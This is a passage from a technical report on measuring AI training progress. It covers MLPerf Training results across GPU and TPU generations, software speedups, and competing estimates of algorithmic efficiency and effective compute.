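| Change | Bandwidth limit | Both latency limits |
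|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s doubles | falls to 1/16 | no change |
| Network bandwidth doubles | 16 times higher | no change |
| Memory bandwidth doubles | 4 times higher | no change |
| Latency halves | no change | 4 times higher |
| Permissible batch size doubles | 4 times higher | 4 times higher |
| Number of layers halves | 4 times higher | 4 times higher |
| Training time doubles | 4 times higher | 4 times higher |

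A cluster of faster chips can still do everything a cluster of slower ones can, so the first entry does not mean that faster chips make large runs impossible. But the faster cluster's utilisation starts to fall at a smaller run size. Beyond that size, the higher peak speed overstates the gain in useful speed, as it did with the H100.

FLOP/s per dollar has the same weakness. If chip prices halve, a developer can buy twice as many chips for the same budget. Doubling the number of chips doubles the work done well below the bandwidth limit, but multiplies it by only about 1.6 beyond that limit and adds nothing at the absolute latency limit.

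## Time to train a fixed model

Engineers can measure many of these losses together by timing how long a complete system takes to train a model. The industry consortium MLCommons manages a set of benchmarks for this, called MLPerf Training. Chip makers, server makers and cloud providers run the benchmarks on their own machines and submit the results, usually twice a year. The 2026 rounds were v6.0 in June and v6.1 in November, which included the first results for NVIDIA's Rubin.

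### What the clock measures

Each benchmark sets a model, a dataset and a quality target. The result is the wall-clock time a system takes to reach the target. In v5.0, for example, Llama 3.1 405B had to reach a loss of 5.6 on C4, a large collection of web text. For a language model, the time depends on:

time to train = (tokens needed × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU)

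Training takes longer when chips wait for memory or for other chips, because waiting lowers model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Batches above the critical batch size also lengthen training, because they increase the number of tokens needed. Throughput doesn't measure this second effect, which is why MLPerf times training to a target, according to Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction*. Suppose doubling both the number of chips and the batch size doubles throughput. If the larger batch needs 20% more tokens to reach the target, training is only 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67 times as fast.

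Under the rules in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, submitters run each benchmark several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. The averages still vary by about ±2.5% for image benchmarks and ±5% for the others. In the *closed* division, everyone trains the same model, so the results compare hardware and software. An older version of the rules, MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, also requires the same optimizer. In the *open* division, submitters may change the model or the training method.

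One open-division entry shows how strongly the batch size can affect the result. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the server maker HPE describes training Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of GB300s, which took 475 minutes at first. Shortening the warm-up, the phase in which the learning rate rises at the start of training, cut this to 158 minutes, and also using a smaller batch cut it to 50. If HPE used all 72 GPUs in the rack, its best run took 3,600 GPU-minutes. In the closed division, the cloud provider CoreWeave took 9.77 minutes on 4,096 GB300s, or about 40,000 GPU-minutes. Batches that suit thousands of GPUs make a small cluster process far more text than necessary. However, warm-up takes up much of the time only because the test is so short, so most of HPE's speedup would not occur in a run of 810,000 steps.

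### DeepSeek-V3 in about fifty steps

The largest benchmark in both 2026 rounds uses DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. MLCommons (2026) set a target loss of 3.6 and a minimum batch of 15,360 texts of 4,096 tokens, or 63 million tokens in total. This minimum batch is close to the largest used in DeepSeek's own training, and it stops submitters from setting records with unrealistically small batches.

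Submitters start from a partly trained model. If the test began earlier in training, the router would distribute tokens unevenly among the experts for about half of the test, which would not be representative of a long run. MLCommons made the starting model by training DeepSeek's published model for another 50 steps to adapt it to the benchmark's different tokenizer.

The test's speed gives a rough estimate of its size. In June, NVIDIA reported that a GB300 processed 6,338 tokens per second when training this model. In November, 1,024 GB300s reached the target in 8.03 minutes. At the June speed, they would have processed about 3.1 billion tokens in 50 steps. This takes 7 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The hypothetical run from the first section is therefore about 45,000 times as large.

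### Scaling from hundreds of chips to thousands

Hardwareluxx, a German technology site, lists the v6.0 times for several cluster sizes. It labels them as seconds, but NVIDIA's table and CoreWeave's statement show that they are minutes. The v6.1 times for NVIDIA's chips come from NVIDIA and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA skaliert bis 10.240 GPUs und Google hält Schritt*, and those for Google's Ironwood come from IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. The table uses these times to calculate scaling efficiency.

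| Chip and round | Number of chips | Minutes to target | Speed-up | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, v6.0 | 512 to 8,192 | 27.612 to 3.340 | 8.3 | 52% |
| GB200, v6.0 | 2,048 to 8,192 | 7.844 to 3.340 | 2.3 | 59% |
| GB300, v6.0 | 2,048 to 8,192 | 5.535 to 2.021 | 2.7 | 68% |
| GB300, v6.1 | 1,024 to 8,192 | 8.03 to 1.53 | 5.2 | 66% |
| Ironwood, v6.1 | 2,048 to 4,096 | 5.03 to 2.62 | 1.9 | 96% |
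| Ironwood, v6.1 | 2,048 to 8,192 | 5.03 to 1.70 | 3.0 | 74% |
| Rubin, v6.1 | 256 to 1,024 | 16.12 to 4.14 | 3.9 | 97% |

The GB200's efficiency fell with each increase in cluster size. It was 88% for the step from 512 to 2,048 GPUs, 81% from 2,048 to 4,096 and 72% from 4,096 to 8,192. These runs are close to strong scaling, because the batch hardly grows with the cluster. At the minimum batch size, there are 30 texts per GPU on 512 GPUs but fewer than two on 8,192.

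In the GB300 results that CoreWeave submitted in v6.0, the largest cluster used 46% more GPU time than the smallest to train the same model, though CoreWeave described its scaling as "near-linear". In v6.1, using 25% more GB300s (10,240 instead of 8,192) made training only 11% faster.

Google reports that Ironwood scaled to 4,096 chips with 96% efficiency, but does not give the starting point. The published times match this figure if the baseline is 2,048 chips, which would be a single doubling. Efficiency for the next doubling, to 8,192 chips, was only 77%. From 2,048 to 8,192 chips, Ironwood's efficiency was 74%, compared with 68% for the GB300 in June, though Google had five more months to improve its software. In the November round, 8,192 GB300s finished training in 1.53 minutes, while 8,192 Ironwood chips took 1.70 minutes.

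Rubin's 97% also comes from a range of GPU counts where scaling is easier. In the same round, Google's cloud service took 31.96 minutes with 256 GB300s, and NVIDIA took 8.03 minutes with 1,024. These results imply a scaling efficiency of over 99%, although they come from different operators. Rubin's result therefore gives little indication of how well Rubin would scale to 8,192 GPUs.

Efficiencies over different ranges are easier to compare per doubling of the number of GPUs. The GB200's 52% over four doublings averages 85% per doubling. Cisco reported 76–80% for a single doubling in language-model training. At 78% per doubling, efficiency would fall to 37% after four doublings.

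Smaller jobs usually scale worse because there is less work to divide among the GPUs. GPT-OSS 20B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3.6 billion active parameters, took 96.46 minutes to train on eight B200s at the cloud provider Lambda and 26.98 minutes on 64 at CoreWeave, a scaling efficiency of 45%. Scaling measured on a small model would therefore underestimate how well a frontier model uses a large cluster.

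### New chips compared with their ratings

The best way to compare generations of chips is to keep the number of chips the same. In v6.1, CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 Rubin GPUs in 17.65 minutes, 2.7 times as fast as on 256 GB200s. On Llama 3.1 8B, 72 Rubin GPUs took 7.16 minutes, 1.9 times as fast as 72 GB200s, which took 13.70. NVIDIA (2026) compared Rubin with the newer GB300 on all seven benchmarks of the round.

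The next table compares these gains with the ratios of peak FLOP/s, assuming that the GB300 is as fast as the GB200 at 16 and 8 bits and 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Measured gain | Rated gain, 16-bit | Rated gain, 8-bit | Rated gain, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| GB200 to Rubin | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
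| GB300 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| GB300 to Rubin | Six other benchmarks | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| GB200 to GB300 | DeepSeek-V3, v6.0 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A forecaster who assumed that Rubin would train models 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 would have overestimated the gain by 30% for DeepSeek-V3 and by over 80% for Llama 3.1 8B. The 16-bit ratio of 1.6 is closer to most of the results, but it underestimates the gain for DeepSeek-V3. Rubin also has 2.75 times the GB200's memory bandwidth and twice its NVLink bandwidth, which may explain why DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, gained more.

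The GB300 improved on the GB200 by more than the difference in their ratings. At 8,192 GPUs it was 1.65 times as fast, even though its peak speed is higher only in 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA attributes the gain to the GB300's larger memory and power budget. More memory lets developers divide the model among fewer chips and avoid recomputing intermediate results.

The benchmarking company KRAI found that power had a similar effect with older chips. It compared the H200 with the GH200, which combines a GPU of the same generation with a CPU on one module. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B took 30–35% longer on the GH200. KRAI attributes this mainly to power, since the GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700.

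Rubin sped up reinforcement learning less than it sped up the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark. A new benchmark in v6.1 uses reinforcement learning to improve the coding ability of the language model Qwen3.5 397B, which has to generate answers between updates. With 64 GPUs, Rubin was only 1.4 times as fast as the GB300. Hardwareluxx found that larger clusters helped much less on this benchmark than on DeepSeek-V3. Google ran generation and learning at the same time to reduce waiting, and its training chips were idle less than 3% of the time. If reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, a trend based only on pre-training benchmarks will probably overstate hardware progress.

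### Faster software on the same chips

Comparing the same chips across rounds shows how much software contributes. On 8,192 GB300s, the training time for DeepSeek-V3 fell from 2.02 to 1.53 minutes between June and November, a 32% speedup. Hardwareluxx puts the gains on unchanged hardware between the two rounds at about 20% for AMD and 20–85% for NVIDIA, depending on the model.

NVIDIA had already raised the GB300's useful speed on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s in the three months before the June round, a gain of 27%. Combining small operations and keeping the computer's main processor from delaying the GPUs contributed at least 8%, and faster routing of tokens to experts another 5%. Together with the improvements in scheduling and pipeline balance described earlier, these account for roughly the whole gain:

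1.08 × 1.05 × 1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.27

The same work on small operations and processor delays made GPT-OSS 20B 93% faster. A gain this large is possible only when the software was using the chip poorly, so NVIDIA cannot repeat it many times.

Some gains that look like better software come from shorter number formats. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements of 11–19% on the same chips over about seven months. During that time, AMD also switched from FP8 to the 4-bit format MXFP4, which roughly doubles the rated throughput. The improvements therefore reflect both software and number format, and they are far smaller than the increase in rated throughput.

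Training times can also stop improving for a while. The best time for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs was 0.40 minutes in both November 2025 and June 2026. NVIDIA set the November record.

Software also affects comparisons between generations. NVIDIA had tuned its software for the GB300 over several rounds before Rubin first appeared in November. It has since reported faster Rubin times on three benchmarks with newer software, though MLCommons has not verified those times. The measured gain from the GB300 to Rubin is therefore likely to grow.

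### What runs of a few minutes leave out

A run that lasts two minutes hardly tests reliability. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a cluster of 8,192 chips would be interrupted about every six hours, so the chance of an interruption during the 2.02-minute run is about 0.5%. Some preparation also happens before timing starts. AMD's software, for example, compiles its programs during a warm-up on synthetic data and then resets the model.

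Low-precision formats are also harder to judge in short runs. According to *MLPerf Training v6.0*, from the investor newsletter What The Chip Happened, 64 of 227 results in the June round used 4-bit arithmetic. The quality target catches some problems. For example, AMD could not reach it for Llama 2 70B with MXFP4 alone, so its engineers switched to FP8 partway through the run. But in NVIDIA's 10-trillion-token experiment, the penalty for FP4 grew only late in training, and a 3-billion-token test is too short to show that.

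Submitters also choose which results to enter. AMD's chips appeared in only four of the seven benchmarks in v6.0, and neither 2026 round has an AMD result for DeepSeek-V3. A missing entry could mean poor performance, since companies have little reason to publish a slow result, but it could also mean a lack of engineers or interest.

Published entries have often been tuned for months. Ordinary users may get less performance from the same hardware, although AMD's partners came within 6% of AMD's own results on two language models. CoreWeave took 9% longer than NVIDIA to train DeepSeek-V3 on 256 Rubin GPUs.

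MLPerf times do not include a price either. In June, at 2,048 GPUs, the GB300 was 1.42 times as fast as the GB200. If a GB300 rack costs 1.2 times as much to run, as SemiAnalysis estimated, it does only 1.42 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.18 times as much training per dollar. For chips with a larger difference in price, the faster one could do less training per dollar.

### Building a longer series

The best time in each round gives the simplest long series, but it depends heavily on who enters the largest cluster. In 2021, Embedded Computing Design's *MLCommons Release MLPerf Training v1.0 Results* reported improvements of up to 2.1 times since the previous round, from hardware, software and larger systems combined. The table shows how misleading best times can be for five benchmarks that appeared in both v5.1 (November 2025) and v6.0 (June 2026).

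| Benchmark | Best time in v5.1 | Best time in v6.0 | GPU-minutes, v5.1 | GPU-minutes, v6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 min on 5,120 GPUs | 7.07 min on 8,192 | 51,200 | 57,900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 min on 512 | 4.46 min on 1,024 | 2,660 | 4,570 |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 0.40 min on 512 | 0.40 min on 512 | 205 | 205 |
| FLUX.1 (images) | 12.5 min on 1,152 | 17.1 min on 512 | 14,400 | 8,760 |
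| DLRM-DCNv2 (recommendations) | 0.71 min on 64 | 0.67 min on 64 | 45 | 43 |

The record training speed for Llama 3.1 405B rose by 41%, but only because the cluster grew by 60%, and each GPU did less useful work per minute. For FLUX.1, the best training time got longer, but the GPU time needed fell by 39%, partly because the cluster was smaller and GPUs usually work more efficiently in smaller clusters.

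A better series multiplies ratios between results that differ in only one respect:

hardware gain = old chip's time ÷ new chip's time, in the same round

software gain = earlier time ÷ later time, on the same chips

For DeepSeek-V3, the GB300 was 1.42 times as fast as the GB200 in June. Software made the GB300 1.32 times as fast by November, when Rubin was 1.94 times as fast as the GB300. The product gives the total gain from the GB200 in June to Rubin in November:

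1.42 × 1.32 × 1.94 ≈ 3.6

The two hardware gains alone multiply to 2.75, close to the 2.7 that CoreWeave measured directly. The agreement depends partly on the cluster sizes, since using the GB300's gain at 8,192 GPUs instead of 2,048 would give 3.2.

Random errors accumulate slowly in such a chain. If each time is uncertain by 5%, a ratio of two is uncertain by about 7%, and a product of ten independent ratios by about 22%. Over five years, a 22% error would shift the estimated annual growth rate by about 4 percentage points.

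The choice of benchmark can matter much more. NVIDIA's gains from the GB300 to Rubin range from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the benchmark. If the choice made as much difference in each of four generations, the highest and lowest series would differ by a factor of four. New benchmarks can also exaggerate progress, because engineers find the easiest software improvements soon after a model enters the suite.

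Chaining across a change of model requires a system that ran both models in the same round. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B were both in v6.0, the last round for Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-3 left the suite after v4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B replaced it in v5.0, so no round contains both. A forecaster has to link those two models through a smaller benchmark, such as fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, and assume that chips improved equally on small and large jobs.

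## Effective compute

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses this pair to show how far training methods have improved. *Effective compute* expresses such improvements as if they were extra hardware. It is the training compute that a reference method would need to match a model's performance. Dividing effective compute by the compute actually used gives the algorithmic efficiency. For leading models, effective compute is always an estimate, because nobody wants to spend more than the original run cost to train an equally good model with an outdated method.

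### From image recognition to safety policies

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much less compute it took to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained newer image classifiers from public code and counted the FLOP each one needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass:

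22 × 2 = 44 times less compute

The 44-fold gain means that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months. This result depends on details of training. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. A smoother learning rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of 2 to 4.

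Hernandez and Brown then combined this trend with the growth of the largest training runs. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in these runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold. They considered this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work. It applies an efficiency gain measured at AlexNet's level of performance to much larger runs.

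Forecasters soon adopted the idea. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that effective compute for image recognition doubled every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* used this rate as its baseline, adjusted for differences between image recognition and the more general models it was forecasting. The rate can shift a forecast by many years. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model originally put the median date for human-level AI around 2050. According to Epoch AI, the blogger Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated progress in methods.

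AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's first framework required them after every doubling. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. All three companies have since revised their policies, so these multiples may no longer apply. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on risk reports and a safety roadmap.

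### Adding time to a scaling law

Outsiders have to infer progress from published models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a scaling law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. For a fixed method, the law relates a model's loss to its size and training data:

loss = A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

To represent better methods, they replaced the actual numbers of parameters and tokens with effective ones that grow with the publication date:

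effective parameters = parameters × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = tokens × e^(b × years)

Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so their growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 20 months and effective tokens every 14.5 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months. This was the study's central estimate, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, developers needed about 2.7 times less compute each year to reach the same loss, a figure forecasters often round to 3. Over the whole period, the gain was about 22,000-fold.

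Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of size. The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval for the same approach widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

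### Comparing models of equal ability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. To isolate the effect of compute, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained four models of different sizes with the same recipe. They assumed that:

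capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the method. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. More compute alone would have had the same effect if it had grown each year by a factor of:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The range around this estimate is 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20. A lower k means that compute appears to help less, so the calculation attributes more of the progress to better methods. The study found no explanation for Llama 3.1's low k and treated that estimate as less reliable.

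The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, measured how quickly developers catch up with capabilities that others have already reached. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on this index, the paper tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach that score, and fitted a line to these records. For 2023 to 2025, the weighted average of the slopes showed the compute needed for a given score falling by a factor of about 60 a year, while the median slope showed a factor of 16.

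The slopes for individual scores ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year. A critic commenting on the full LessWrong post took this range as a sign that the method is unreliable, and also suspected that two models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high result. Without them, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the second objection. The post's author expects catch-up progress of about 20× in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

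Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier because of *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which retained 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with only 3% of its training compute. Counting only the small model's compute gives an apparent efficiency gain of more than 30 times. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took 3% more compute than training BERT alone. MIRI's estimate is therefore better evidence of how quickly the compute needed to copy a capability falls than of how good the next frontier model will be.

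Epoch AI has no official current estimate of progress in algorithmic efficiency. Its *Trends in AI* gives growth rates only for other quantities, such as training compute and chip prices. The closest substitute is a personal guess by its researcher Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 and 2025 studies. In the article about gpt-oss-20b, he estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of around 10 a year when all training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

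### Testing innovations one at a time

Ho finds his own estimate hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two have broadly similar designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the earlier estimate of 22,000.

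They compared modern transformers, the attention-based models now in general use, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the individual gains would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured gain was only 7.9 because the benefits overlapped. Even with rough estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better division of text into tokens, the total was far below 22,000:

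7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the gap widened with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 3.4 and 29 times less to reach 2.5. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and divided the gain into three parts:

352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of parameters and data) × 2.6 (other innovations) ≈ 3,400

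This corresponds to a factor of 2.1 per year. The first two factors both grow with scale and together account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The total still differs from the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, which might be due to data, tokens, smaller innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

The main weakness of this result is that the curve has to be extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude, because, as Epoch AI notes, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP. If the estimated gain from each tenfold increase in compute were 10% too high, the errors would compound and the result would be about 1.6 times the correct value. Researchers have also spent much less effort on making LSTMs work well at large scale, and better settings might narrow the gap.

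The table compares the estimates so far. They cover different periods and answer somewhat different questions.

| Source | What it compares | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers with AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Transformers and LSTMs, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | – |
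| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores of frontier models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

### Why there is no single multiplier

A method can have a constant efficiency gain only if its loss falls at the same rate as the reference method's when compute grows. Suppose the old method has a loss of 10 × C^−0.050, where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). Its loss falls by 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, as in Kaplan and colleagues' trend. A new method has a slightly better exponent, and its loss is 10 × C^−0.055. The two losses are equal when:

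C_old^0.050 = C_new^0.055

C_old = C_new^1.1

The efficiency gain is C_old ÷ C_new, or C_new^0.1.

| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^3 | 2.0 × 10^3 | 2.0 |
| 10^5 | 3.2 × 10^5 | 3.2 |
| 10^8 | 6.3 × 10^8 | 6.3 |

The new method's efficiency gain has no single value and depends partly on which run the comparison starts from. The old method needs 6.3 times as much compute to match a new-method run of 10^8. But the new method needs about 1.9 × 10^7 to match an old-method run of 10^8, a gain of only 5.3 times.

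The measured gain also grows with training compute, even if the method never changes. If compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, the gain in this example grows by a factor of 5^0.1 ≈ 1.17, or 17% a year. An outside observer could easily mistake this growth for a series of new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the historical trend in actual models may have come from this effect of growing compute.

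The size of this effect is hard to determine from past data. Ho and colleagues (2024) also tried versions of the scaling law in which the exponents could differ or change over time, and these predicted the losses of other models almost as well as the version with constant exponents. The 2025 study assumes that k is constant because there was too little data to test whether it changes.

Because of scale dependence, developers with small compute budgets also gain less from algorithmic progress. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it may have reduced the compute needed by a developer with only 10^16 FLOP by a factor of about 20 over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain from a doubling of hardware performance every two years. In the example above, a test at 1 petaflop/s-day would show no advantage for the new method, and a smaller test would favour the old one. Researchers who select ideas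 in small experiments can therefore discard some of the best ones. Conversely, many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and is quoted by Epoch AI.

If the best methods need large amounts of compute, progress in methods might slow when compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model:

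capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and compute) × compute

If algorithm quality is 100 and compute is 10, capability is 100. Doubling algorithm quality leaves capability unchanged, while doubling compute raises it to 400. However, the same paper gives another possible explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have looked for other methods. Past scale dependence is therefore only weak evidence about what would happen if compute were limited.

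### Dependence on the reference and the test

The choice of reference method can determine whether measured progress is rapid or zero. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of dense transformers.

A forecaster can avoid confusion by stating which method is the reference and using that method's scaling law. In the worked example, a fivefold increase in compute for the new method raises effective compute, measured against the old method, by a factor of 5^1.1 ≈ 5.9. Putting 5.9 into the old method's scaling law gives the right loss, as does putting 5 into the new method's law. Putting 5.9 into the new method's law counts the better exponent twice. This mistake is easy to make because published efficiency trends often use an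 old method as the reference, while published scaling laws usually describe recent models.

Measured progress also depends on the choice of test. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares the Chinese model Qwen3 with the older Llama 2. Qwen3's developers trained it on large amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble common benchmarks. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages and probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008. Millidge considers that knowledge unimportant, but a test of it would show negative progress from Llama 2 to Qwen3.

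Hernandez and Brown found some evidence that the measured rate of efficiency progress depends only slightly on the performance level chosen. Efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50. The rate varied much more between tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed for a given quality fell by a factor of 61 in three years.

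### Better data and post-training

Part of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model recipes. They chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text. They measured how much compute each combination needed to reach the same average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

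With 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data raised efficiency 12-fold, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe raised it 3.7-fold. Changing both raised it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold increase, so here too the benefits seem to overlap.

These results may not hold for frontier models. Small models can learn only a limited amount, so careful data selection helps them a lot. Large models need far more text, and strict filtering may leave so little that they have to be trained on the same text many times. Patel and Han also think that the main value of better recipes was to make larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, which a comparison at 10^19 FLOP can't show. Their choice of benchmarks also affected the ranking of datasets. A collection with scientific papers, legal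 opinions and patents did worse than an older collection of web pages, probably because the benchmarks barely test what these sources add.

The definition of effective compute arguably doesn't require progress to come from algorithms. If the reference method includes its training data, better data counts as a real gain, and the only mistake is calling that gain algorithmic. But the source of the gain affects whether the trend will continue. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of the web, and there is a limit to how well developers can filter a fixed archive. Synthetic data might remove this limit, but the experiment did not test it.

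Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. If a study leaves that compute out, some of the gain from using more compute for reinforcement learning looks like an improvement in methods. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the gains from early reasoning models on difficult science and maths questions were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. These models also use more compute per answer because they write long chains of reasoning first, and effective compute includes their higher scores but not this extra compute.

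### Gains shared by hardware and software

Some improvements depend on both chips and methods. Counting FLOP assigns each gain to one of them, though the choice is partly arbitrary.

| Improvement | FLOP needed for the same performance | Useful FLOP/s | Where most of the gain appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | slightly more | higher | Peak FLOP/s |
| Mixture-of-experts models | fewer | often lower | Algorithmic efficiency |
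| FlashAttention | unchanged | higher | Utilisation |

FP4 chips speed up training only because engineers found ways to keep training stable with 4-bit numbers. The chip's rated speed includes the whole gain, while the small drop in model quality lowers algorithmic efficiency. By the earlier estimate, a 1% higher loss is equivalent to about 18% less compute. If a chip runs twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8 and the loss is 1% higher, the effective gain is at most 2 × 0.82 ≈ 1.6.

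Mixture-of-experts models can reduce the FLOP needed for training, but how much time this saves depends on the hardware. Suppose such a model needs half the FLOP of a dense model with the same performance, but its demands on memory and communication lower utilisation from 40% to 30%. Training is then 2 × 30/40 = 1.5 times as fast. A larger group of chips with fast links could bring utilisation back to 40%, which would make training twice as fast.

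FlashAttention is code that calculates attention with less memory traffic. It saves time and energy but leaves the FLOP count unchanged, so Gundlach and colleagues' measure doesn't include these savings. The same is true of most of the software gains in MLPerf. Hernandez and Brown also left out gains from lower precision and better GPU use. They pointed to DAWNBench, a competition in which the cost of training an image classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The FLOP needed for that accuracy had fallen by only a factor of 10 in about four years. The rest of the saving came from cheaper computing and better hardware use.

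Forecasters can therefore count a gain twice if they multiply a hardware trend by a software trend based on costs. A consistent calculation uses the same system for both parts:

effective FLOP/s = useful FLOP/s × algorithmic efficiency

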